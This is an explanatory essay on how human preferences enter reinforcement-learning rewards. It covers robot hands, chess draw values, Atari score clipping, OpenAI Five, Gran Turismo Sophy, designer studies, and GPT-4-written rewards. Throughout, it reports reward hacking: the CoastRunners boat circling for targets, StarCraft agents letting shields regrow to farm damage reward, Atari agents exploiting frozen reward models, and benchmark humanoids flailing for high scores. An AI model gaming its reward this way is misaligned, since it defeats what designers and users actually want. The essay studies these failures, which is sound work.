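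They took human hand postures from a collection of 100,000 hours of first-person video and converted them to the joints of each robot hand. They then calculated the main patterns in which the joints move together, such as all the fingers curling. During training, each command is

command = the policy's choice + independent variation of each joint + random variation along the human patterns

At the start, the two kinds of variation are equally large, and their total is the same as in ordinary training. The policy can still move every joint separately. After training, the robot no longer needs the human patterns.

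| Test | Ordinary variation | With human patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Moving tools in simulation, goals in a row | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Turning a cube in simulation, goals in a row | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Turning a cube on a physical hand, goals in a row | 8.45 | 11.90 |
| Using tools on a physical hand, share of the movement completed | 33% | 82% |

The simulation results are averages over five training runs, but the physical tests used one policy per method, so the large difference in tool use could partly reflect a lucky or unlucky run.

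The two policies also held the tools differently. The one trained with ordinary variation usually wedged a tool between the pad of the middle finger and the backs of the two fingers beside it, where it slipped easily. The one trained with human patterns used the pads of the thumb, index and middle fingers, as a person might. Training with a human-shaped hand evidently doesn't always produce human grasps without human patterns, though it did for Dactyl. It is hard to say why, because the tasks, hands and amount of training differ.

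Gupta and colleagues also replaced the human patterns with random ones that had the same spread. The random patterns did worse than ordinary variation, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from how people coordinate their fingers and not just from moving several joints at once.

The benefit was largest when training included little other guidance. In a task where two Allegro Hands had to move a box along a recorded path, the human patterns raised a tracking accuracy score from 0.46 to 0.80 when the reward covered only the box's path. When training also included rewards for hand movement and contact, and a temporary force that guided the box, the two methods did about equally well in most tests. Human hand data and hand-designed guidance seem to solve much the same problem of getting the fingers into a useful position.

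## Game scores used as rewards

Engineers have to write a reward for a robot hand, but a game comes with its own way of keeping score. In board games such as chess and Go, researchers usually reward only the result. In arcade games they usually reward the points total, which the game's makers designed to guide and please human players. In long games, where a result or a useful number of points comes too rarely for an agent to learn from, researchers often add terms of their own, which can reflect their preferences.

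### What a draw is worth

Designers usually give the agent 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. Because the task is to win, they have little room to apply their own preferences when setting the values for a win and a loss, but they have more when setting the value for a draw.

Suppose a chess program can take a certain draw or play on. If it plays on, it wins with probability p and otherwise loses, so playing on is worth

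p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The expected score from playing on, 2p − 1, is greater than 0 when p is above 50 percent. If the designer values a draw at d instead of 0, the program should play on when 2p − 1 is greater than d, or equivalently when p is greater than (1 + d)/2.

Playing on may also end in a draw, but only wins and losses affect the decision. The program should take the risk if its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing is greater than (1 + d)/(1 − d).

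| Value of a draw | Who might choose it | Chance of winning needed, if the game must be decisive | Wins needed per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | A player who must win the last round | Any chance at all | 0 |
| −1/3 | A football league that gives 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw | 33% | 0.5 |
| 0 | The usual convention | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | A player happy to draw with a stronger opponent | 75% | 3 |

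If a chess program has a 40 percent chance of winning and will otherwise lose, it should accept a draw under the usual scoring, where a draw is worth half a win. It should play on under the football rule, where a draw is worth a third of a win. The rules of chess are the same in both cases, so the value assigned to a draw encodes a preference about risk.

A designer may well choose 0 for a technical reason, without thinking about risk. Agents often learn by playing against copies of themselves, and if a draw is worth 0, the two players' rewards always add up to zero, so whatever helps one hurts the other equally. With a draw worth −1/3, the rewards add up to −2/3 after a draw, and both players have a reason to avoid one.

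### Margin, length and style

An agent rewarded only for the result of a game has no incentive to win by a larger or smaller margin. In Go, a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty. A teacher who wanted the agent to give a pupil close games would need a different reward.

Without discounting, the agent is also indifferent to the length of the game. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a win after 40 moves is worth 0.67 at the start of the game and a win after 80 moves is worth 0.45. The agent then has a reason to win quickly and, if it is losing, to prolong the game.

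A reward based only on a game's result does not favour any particular style of play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move, called a shoulder hit, was on the fifth line from the edge, but players learn to use it only on the third or fourth. Some people thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo had started by imitating human games, but its reward had no term for following convention. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, rediscovered the corner sequences that people use and later dropped some of them in favour of its own.

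Some human players also care about how reliably they do well, which an average result doesn't capture. In the board game Diplomacy, the agent Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power, leaving its western border open to a French attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop a related agent, suspects that copying this opening would improve an experienced player's average result, but doesn't play it because it risks throwing away a game that might otherwise have gone well. Dharna and colleagues suggest that people often give extra weight to the worst outcomes, while reinforcement learning favours the highest average. A designer who shared Zijlstra's dislike of that risk could lower the reward for bad results, much as the designer of a chess agent can raise the value of a draw.

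### Clipping an arcade score

The scoring system of an arcade game reflects many more human decisions than a win or loss does. For example, a designer may have made one target worth ten times as much as another, perhaps because it was harder to hit or more exciting. The reward for an agent trained on the raw score would include all of these judgments.

Game scores used as rewards are usually clipped to between −1 and 1, which removes the difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000. Castro explains that the researchers who introduced clipping in 2015 did so because the size of scores varies widely between games, and clipping let them use the same training settings for all of them.

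Suppose one route through a level gives three rewards of 10 points and another gives a single reward of 1,000. The game's makers clearly meant the second route to be better. Clipping each reward to 1 makes the first route worth 3 and the second worth 1, so the agent should take the first.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. A perfect game of all strikes brings one large reward of 300 points. Clipping the reward turns that into 1, so the agent does better by knocking the pins down one at a time. This removes the game makers' preference for strikes from the reward, though the researchers who clipped the score wanted only to make training easier.

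Another software setting can add a preference that the score lacks. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and some researchers end a training attempt when the agent loses the first one. Toromanoff and colleagues say this can help the agent learn to avoid dying, but they recommend against it because it gives the agent extra knowledge about the game. According to Castro, the setting can change results substantially, and two popular software libraries turn it on by default while two others leave it off. A researcher who keeps a library's default can therefore train a more cautious agent without intending to.

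### When people disagree with the score

Researchers can study how human judgment differs from a game's score by replacing the score with human ratings. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long, and a network trained on their choices supplied the reward. The agents also learned from recordings of an expert player. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents the same way but had a program choose between the clips using the real score.

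In the car-racing game Enduro, the reward learned from people agreed well with the score. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its tiles, people's choices didn't distinguish between changing one tile and changing two. The learned reward still agreed with the score over longer stretches of play.

The score and the human rater's judgments differed in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with many ways to die. The score has no penalty for dying, but the rater marked deaths down. The agent trained on the rater's judgments became passive and scored poorly, while agents trained on the program's choices did much better. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

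These preferences clearly affected the agents, but not in the way the raters would have wanted. Someone who marks down deaths in an adventure game probably wants the character to explore carefully rather than hardly move. The evidence is limited because Ibarz and colleagues had only one training run with human ratings for each game. They attribute part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge to labelling mistakes, which do more harm in this game than in most.

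"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" measured success in Atari games by the game score. By that measure, any agent that follows a rater whose priorities differ from the score will look worse, even if the rater likes the result.

### A boat race and a dungeon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the best-known example of a score that didn't match a game's purpose. In CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and earn points for hitting targets along the way, but not directly for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would still mean a good race.

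The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. It also scored more than was possible by completing the course normally.

CoastRunners was a web game, according to the description of OpenAI's own screenshot, although Dharna and colleagues present it as an Atari game. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That describes their effect fairly, but by OpenAI's account the targets were part of the game's own score, so the researchers' mistake was trusting a score someone else had designed rather than writing a bad reward term themselves.

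A bonus for finishing the race might not have helped unless it was large. Suppose that circling earns 10 points a second, and that the agent's discount factor makes an endless stream of points worth about as much as 60 seconds of undiscounted points. Circling is then always worth about 600 points, so even just before the finish line, the agent should turn back unless the bonus is greater than that. Further away, the bonus would have to be greater still, because the agent discounts later rewards.

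Loops like this can also come from a failure to learn rather than a flaw in the score. In the Atari game Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues saw an agent repeatedly collect the same bonus, which reappeared whenever the agent changed level, until time ran out. The agent finished with a poor score. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, it had failed to learn what the score rewarded, since other ways of playing would have earned more.

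The dungeon game NetHack seems to fall between the two. Its goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for this would get no useful feedback. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there, which earned points without bringing them closer to the amulet. It isn't clear whether this was the best way to score points or only the best these agents could manage.

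### Why people understand what the points are for

A person who starts CoastRunners sees boats on a course and knows it is a race. The targets are an extra, and their position along the route encourages the player to keep moving. The game's makers did not need to give points for finishing, because they could rely on players wanting to finish. The score was therefore only part of the goal, and players supplied the rest from what they knew about races.

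Toromanoff and colleagues make the same point about Atari games. A player expects that climbing a ladder is probably good and touching a skull is probably bad, even though neither changes the score straight away. In River Raid, the player's plane needs fuel. Shooting a fuel container gives points at once, while collecting it lets the plane fly for longer. Their agents didn't learn to value the fuel and soon died. Collecting fuel leads to a higher total score in the long run, which a person understands before playing but an agent has to discover by trial and error.

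The Atari agent learns only from the screen and a clipped reward. It has no manual, and it starts training with no information about what fuel, a race or a skull is. People also sometimes chase points at the expense of a game's purpose, especially when there is a high-score table, but they can usually tell that apart from playing the game as intended.

OpenAI suggested several ways to supply the missing knowledge. An agent could copy people, who would nearly all try to finish the race. It could receive occasional human ratings, or learn from many games what a typical racing game is about. Ratings could plausibly stop the circling, since a rater would spot it immediately, but they may have to continue throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models that had worked well, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them. In three of the nine games, the agent learned to exploit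 the reward model's errors, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score fell. They found no lasting exploitation when people kept rating the agent's latest behaviour.

A learned reward can also depend on the wrong part of the screen. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict rewards from Atari images. In Breakout, the network relied mainly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, it relied on the score display, which only records what has happened in the game. The digits changed when the reward arrived, and removing the display made the predictions much noisier.

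### Extra rewards that agents can collect repeatedly

When researchers add their own reward terms to a game, they decide which intermediate achievements deserve credit. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test published in 2019, teams of agents fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy quickly, so they rewarded every point of damage to an enemy's health or shield.

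Some enemies have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the test, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to let such enemies recover and then damage them again, even when the agents could have eliminated them.

If an enemy has 100 points of health and a 50-point shield, killing it straight away earns 150 points. An agent that shoots off the shield, waits for it to recover and shoots it off again earns another 50 each time, and can still collect the 100 for health at the end. Subtracting a point for each shield point the enemy regains would remove this gain, much as potential-based shaping removes the gain from stepping back and forth. The damage reward reflects a sensible view of how battles are won, but not the designers' wish for a quick victory.

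A bonus for exploration can fail in a similar way. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red with an extra reward for reaching screens that looked new. The agent left the first house quickly, then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and people kept producing slightly different images. Whidden solved the problem by raising how much a screen had to differ from earlier ones to count as new. The threshold reflected his judgment about what was worth exploring.

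### OpenAI Five and the opinions of Dota players

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, with a reward that included more than twenty hand-set weights.

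The team wrote the reward at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes later. They rewarded things that "humans playing the game generally agree to be good", such as gaining resources and killing enemies. The weights therefore reflect experienced players' views about Dota as well as the goal of winning.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
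| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

Killing an enemy has a weight of −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn reward separately, and the total would otherwise have been too high. Someone who read only the weights could easily conclude, wrongly, that the designers disliked kills.

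The designers did not value a barracks more than victory, even though the base reward was 6 for destroying a barracks and 5 for a win. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so that the greater rewards available late in the game wouldn't dominate training. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3, while a win was still worth 5.

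The reward for health contains a finer judgment. If x is the share of health a hero has left, its health is worth

2 × (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

Losing the first tenth of full health lowers the reward by about 0.10, and losing the last tenth lowers it by about 0.44. The rules of the game don't determine this curve, and the team never tuned it, though most players would agree that health matters more when there is little left.

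They also had to decide how far heroes should share their rewards. A setting called team spirit, written τ, gives each hero

(1 − τ) × the hero's own reward + τ × the team's average reward

Suppose one hero dies, losing 1, so that each of the four others can gain 0.5. The team's total reward is 1 and its average is 0.2. If τ is 0, the hero who dies receives −1, and if τ is 1, every hero receives 0.2. The hero who dies receives a positive reward when τ is above about 0.83. These figures leave out the other team's average reward, which the software also subtracts.

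Berner and colleagues always wanted heroes to play for the team. They set team spirit lower early in training because heroes learned basic skills more easily when they could tell which rewards came from their own actions.

To find out how much the extra terms mattered, the researchers trained a smaller agent that was rewarded only for the result. It learned much more slowly but consistently beat a hand-written program. From watching its games, the researchers thought it was weaker than the ordinary agent early in a game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The human opinions in the reward seem to have affected the agent's style as well as its speed of learning.

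The two agents also discounted the future differently, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the reward. The ordinary agent's discount factor corresponded to a horizon of three minutes, which at the start of a 45-minute game would have reduced a win to less than a millionth of its value. For the agent rewarded only for the result, the researchers lengthened the horizon to an hour, which left the win with about 47 percent of its value.

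Human habits also shaped OpenAI Five outside its reward. People wrote the rules for buying items and improving heroes' abilities. During training, the software randomly varied the purchases, based on what each hero usually buys in human games.

### Penalties for bad manners in a racing game

In a game with only two sides, anything that hurts the opponent helps the player. Motor racing also has rules of fair conduct, and human judges called stewards decide who has broken them. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent meant to win races on the PlayStation without bullying other drivers.

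Most of the racing agent's reward concerned speed. The agent earned reward for progress around the track and lost some for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. This wasn't enough to make it compete with other cars, because it could collect plenty of reward by following a fast opponent and avoiding the risk of a crash. The researchers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars, with an equal penalty for losing ground.

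Collisions were harder to penalise because the game data showed when two cars touched but not who was to blame, and stewards take the context into account. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the researchers' first attempt, which penalised every collision equally. The agent was sometimes too timid and braked when other cars came near. As a demonstration, the team trained another agent with very large penalties, and it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

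The team next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent had caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on those examples and on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without losing reward. About a week before a public event in July 2021, some of the game company's best players told the team that stewards would disqualify these agents.

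The final reward added up three penalties:

- a small one for any contact with another car
- one for running into the back of a car, proportional to the square of the difference in speed
- one, used on a single track, for contact that was probably the agent's fault, such as hitting a car from the side on a straight

Squaring the speed difference makes the penalty for a bump at 10 metres per second 25 times as large as for one at 2 metres per second. This matches the common view that only light contact is forgivable. The small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and the other two penalties could be larger without making the agent avoid every nearby car.

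At the July event, Sony's cars received two penalties for collisions and one warning, while the human drivers received one penalty. An improved version of Sony's agent won the team competition in October.

The ablation by Wurman and colleagues gives unusually direct evidence that a social preference affected how the trained agents drove. When they removed parts of the collision penalties and retrained, the agents drove much more aggressively. Test drivers and stewards, whose opinions the penalties were meant to approximate, judged these agents far too unsporting. Avoiding crashes can also help a driver win, but the incentive to win evidently didn't make the agents sporting enough on its own.

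The agent's behaviour towards other cars depended on its training opponents as well as on the penalties. Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents. Those that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they raced better drivers. Those that practised against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. The best results came from training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents, which the researchers had to select by hand.

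## How the weights are chosen, and by whom

Sony's researchers tried several versions of their collision penalties before settling on one for their racing agent. Most designers arrive at a reward by similar trial and error, and much of the work goes into choosing the weights. Some researchers have instead asked people directly about trade-offs, and since 2023 others have used a language model to design the whole reward.

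### A weight as an exchange rate

A weight determines how much of one thing the robot should give up for another. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) trained the four-legged ANYmal-D and the two-legged TRON1 to reach a goal across difficult ground. Being at the goal has a weight of 100, while squared torque has a weight of −0.00001, once a coefficient inside the formula is included.

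The robot earns the position reward only in the last four seconds of an attempt. If it spends them exactly on the goal, it earns 100 in total, ignoring discounting. If it spends them d metres away, it loses

100 × 0.25d² / (1 + 0.25d²)

Suppose ANYmal could lower the torque in each of its 12 joints from 30 to 20 newton metres by standing slightly off the goal. The squared torque would fall from 900 to 400 per joint, or by 6,000 in total. This shrinks the torque penalty by 0.06 per second, or 0.24 over four seconds. A position error of 10 centimetres lowers the reward by about the same amount, so on these two terms alone, the robot would earn more reward by standing off the goal as long as the error stayed below about 10 centimetres.

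The rate depends on how long each term is active and on the other terms in the reward. The torque penalty applies throughout the attempt, so a saving that lasted 20 seconds would be worth five times as much as one that lasted four. A further reward for standing still at the goal, with a weight of 5, also falls with distance. The last column assumes that the robot receives this reward for the final four seconds and that its stance is otherwise perfect.

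| How long the torque saving lasts | Error worth accepting, position reward only | Error worth accepting, with the standing reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 10 cm | 4 cm |
| 20 seconds | 22 cm | 14 cm |

The weight also depends on the units. If the software measured torque as a fraction of an 80 newton-metre limit, the weight would have to be 0.064 instead of 0.00001 to have the same effect.

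The time step also affects the weights, though less obviously. Zhang and colleagues multiply every weight by the length of a step, 0.02 seconds, so that most penalties add up to the same amount per second however often the policy acts. Tipping over happens only once, so they divide its weight of −10 by 0.02 to cancel the multiplication. Without that division, the penalty would be 0.2, less than the torque saving in the example.

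Multiplying by the time step doesn't work for the smoothness penalty, which squares the change from one command to the next. If the policy acted a hundred times a second instead of fifty, the same sweep of a leg would involve twice as many changes, each half as large. The total penalty would fall to a quarter, even though the weight and the movement were the same.

### Train, watch, adjust

Few designers seem to calculate these exchange rates in advance. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and change whatever they dislike. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars, and all eight teams that described their process had worked this way. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described the reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an attempt, so a reader of the other nine could not have calculated the rates.

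Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts, of whom 92 percent had used trial and error for their latest reward. There is even a joke name for it, "graduate student descent", which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions. (Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network.)

Trial and error lets designers use preferences they can't put into a formula. But they correct only what they notice, and they stop when they are satisfied, so the exact value of the final weight is weak evidence of how strongly they hold a preference.

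### Thirty designers and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards. Their 30 participants, from four American research universities, were 17 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to train an agent for a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty.

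In the game, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry.

The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97 percent of the participants added shaping. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

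In 53 percent of cases, the policy that was best for the final reward was not best for the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most participants (83 percent) had a reward that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many of these rewards failed when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best (a reward of 1), followed by being only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35) and both (−1). Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent gets thirsty after ten steps. Walking to the food earns 9 × 0.3, one step of eating earns 1, and walking back hungry and thirsty earns −9, which totals −5.3. Staying by the water for the same 19 steps earns about 5.7, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

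Those four numbers rank the situations sensibly, but the algorithm adds them up over time. Most participants (83 percent) set their numbers by asking how good each situation was, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. A person can therefore choose weights that sincerely reflect their judgment and still get behaviour they don't want.

The study also tested for overfitting, where a reward suits one learning algorithm or setting but works badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The bar for "better" was low, an average of four more steps without hunger per 200-step game, but some differences were large. With one participant's discarded reward, a standard algorithm averaged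 about 28 such steps per game, compared with 0.2 with the submitted one.

A larger experiment without participants gave a similar result. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). When they compared rankings from different algorithms on 107 rewards, no pair had a correlation above 0.25.

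This evidence comes from one toy game, and most of the designers were students who had an hour for the task. Still, it suggests that weights found by trial and error partly reflect the algorithm the designer happened to be using. It also supports the assumption behind inverse reward design that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants.

### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

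A designer who tunes by watching has to train a new policy after every change. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to check a reward before training. A person compares pairs of behaviours, and software calculates which behaviour in each pair has the higher return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two sets of answers agree:

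coefficient = (A − D) / √((A + D + R)(A + D + H))

A is the number of pairs on which the human and the reward agree, and D is the number on which they disagree. R counts pairs tied only under the reward, and H counts pairs tied only for the human. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the result under the right conditions.

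In an example about driving, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A way of driving that crashes one time in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. If a person would rather stay parked but agrees with the reward on the other five of the six possible comparisons, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Changing the crash to −100 lowers the risky driver's average to −1 and raises the coefficient to 1.

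Any crash value below −90 gives the same perfect score. To narrow the value down, the person would also have to judge smaller risks, such as one crash in a thousand trips.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Seeing the coefficient made them 41 percent more successful at picking a reward that trained a good agent, and 82 percent of them preferred having it.

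Setting weights is harder than choosing between finished rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers, a domain expert, had compared 148 pairs of clips, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

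Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad in 63 percent of trials for the group with the coefficient and 20 percent for the group without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided). The second group's figures are consistent with one of its five members writing a reward that worked perfectly and the other four failing, so one more success could have changed the result. The coefficient saved little work, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

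The participants here were writing down someone else's preferences. This is probably common outside laboratories, where the person who knows the job often isn't the person who writes the code. The final weights can then encode the expert's preferences, the programmer's guesses about them, or both.

### Asking about the trade-off itself

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose that the designer decide what matters before writing any reward terms. The designer lists the objectives of the task and keeps asking why each is important. For a car journey, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. The designer then finds something measurable for each objective, such as minutes and dollars, and an algorithm removes measurements that largely duplicate others.

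The weights come from hypothetical choices, each designed to rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a passenger values a minute at somewhere between $0 and $2. The software asks whether they would pay $10 to arrive ten minutes earlier. If they say yes, a minute is worth at least $1 to them, and the next question asks about $15. Four answers shrink the width of the range from $2 to about 13 cents. More terms complicate the geometry, but the number of questions still grows slowly.

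Shi and Knox offer theory but no experiments. Their method seems to depend on reliable answers, since one careless reply could permanently rule out the passenger's true weights. It also needs reward terms that people understand. Most passengers know roughly what ten minutes are worth to them, but hardly anyone could say whether 10 centimetres of position error is worth 6,000 units of squared torque. For a walking robot, the questions would have to be about things like battery life and noise, and someone would have to work out how the reward terms affect them.

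### Powers of ten

The weights may often not need to be precise. In the reward table of Zhang and colleagues, every penalty weight is a power of ten, from 0.00001 to 1,000. They aimed for each penalty to contribute between a tenth and a hundredth as much as the task rewards, whose weights are 100, 50, 5 and 5. They report that this works without extensive tuning. They used the same rewards to train both the four-legged and the two-legged robot, and both policies ran on hardware.

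Rounding a weight to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of at most about 3.2. In the first example above, that would move the acceptable error from 10 centimetres to between 6 and 17. Two designers whose preferences differed by less than this would often write the same table of weights, so rounded weights encode preferences only coarsely.

Preferences can still enter through the choice of what to penalise. The robots lose the same amount for slipping, hitting themselves, turning too fast and leaping on flat ground. The turning penalty protects the robot's position estimate. A designer who enjoyed the leaps could have left out the leaping penalty. Attempts also end if a thigh accelerates too sharply on landing, a limit the researchers set using typical values from studies of dogs and people. The robots learned to soften or avoid impacts without further tuning of this limit.

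Zhang et al. and Seo et al., who used a short humanoid reward, suggest that a robot's ability to walk doesn't depend on finely tuned weights. Its gait may be more sensitive to the weights, but a success rate wouldn't show that.

### When a language model writes the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the designer's job to the language model GPT-4. Their system works in a loop:

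1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the software can measure. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. The software trains a policy with each one and scores the policies with a fixed measure of success.
3. The software keeps the best reward and gives GPT-4 a summary of how each of its terms changed during training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the loop repeats until it has run five times.

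The system could try up to 400 rewards per task across five separate searches. This is still trial and error, but with far more trials than a person would have the patience to run.

The tasks came from two public collections and covered ten kinds of robot. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on 24 of 29 tasks. The widely quoted figure of 83 percent comes from this count, so it includes ties.

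"Better" meant better by the measure that came with each task. The simulated humanoid was measured by the distance it gained, and most two-handed tasks by whether the object ended up close enough to its target. Neither measure includes effort, noise or appearance, so an expert who traded some speed for a calmer run would have lost the comparison. The same measure also determined the winner in every round of Eureka's search. The preferences of whoever wrote the measure therefore strongly influenced which reward was chosen, even though that person wrote none of the reward.

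GPT-4 also added terms that weren't part of the measure. In a published example where the task is to turn an object to a target orientation, it included a penalty for spinning the object faster than a threshold of 0.5. As printed, the formula does nearly the opposite of what its name suggests. The penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at 1.5, so very fast spinning is almost unpenalized. A person who read only the term's name would think that the model preferred gentle handling.

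The source of such a term is hard to identify. GPT-4 may have learned to include it from rewards that people had published, in which case the term indirectly reflects their preferences. One could test this by having several language models write the reward, keeping the task and the measure fixed, and checking whether the robots move differently.

### Letting people pick the winner

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed measure may miss what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic summary with comments in everyday language about how the humanoid was running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. They then showed 20 students not involved in the research a video of this runner and one of the runner with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, although it was slower and did worse on the original measure.

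Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) use human judgments to guide the search for a reward function in *REvolve*. They point out that anyone who could write a good measure of success for a task like driving could probably write a good reward too. In each round, ten people each watched 20 pairs of videos, chose the better behaviour in each pair and ticked boxes for what they liked or disliked. An Elo system, like the one that rates chess players, turned their votes into scores. GPT-4 then modified successful rewards or combined terms from two of them.

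A fresh group of people compared the finished policies:

| How the reward was made | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, with people's votes | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, with a written measure | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, with people's feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, with a written measure | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

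On the usual Elo scale, the gap between the two versions of REvolve means people would choose the one trained with votes in 57 to 60 percent of comparisons. The advantage is modest, and Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds. But the human feedback helped both methods on all three tasks, and the new viewers had not taken part in the search, so the votes seem to have captured preferences that other people share.

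### High scores and frantic walking

Newer systems often replace the human voters with another model. In RDA, from 2026, a model that can interpret images rates whether the robot completed the task, based on frames of its behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such methods under equal conditions, including the automatic version of REvolve, which has no human voters. REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did better in the group with humanoids. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the coefficients of a weighted sum, as human designers often do.

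Two of the researchers then rated videos for whether the robot did the task and whether it did so in the way they expected. Of 73 ratings of how naturally the humanoids moved, 70 were zero. Nine of the 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The robots flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl.

The benchmark's hand-written reward was part of the problem. The researchers programmed one robot to hop along facing backwards and another to rock in place, and these scored about as well. In a patient-care simulation, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

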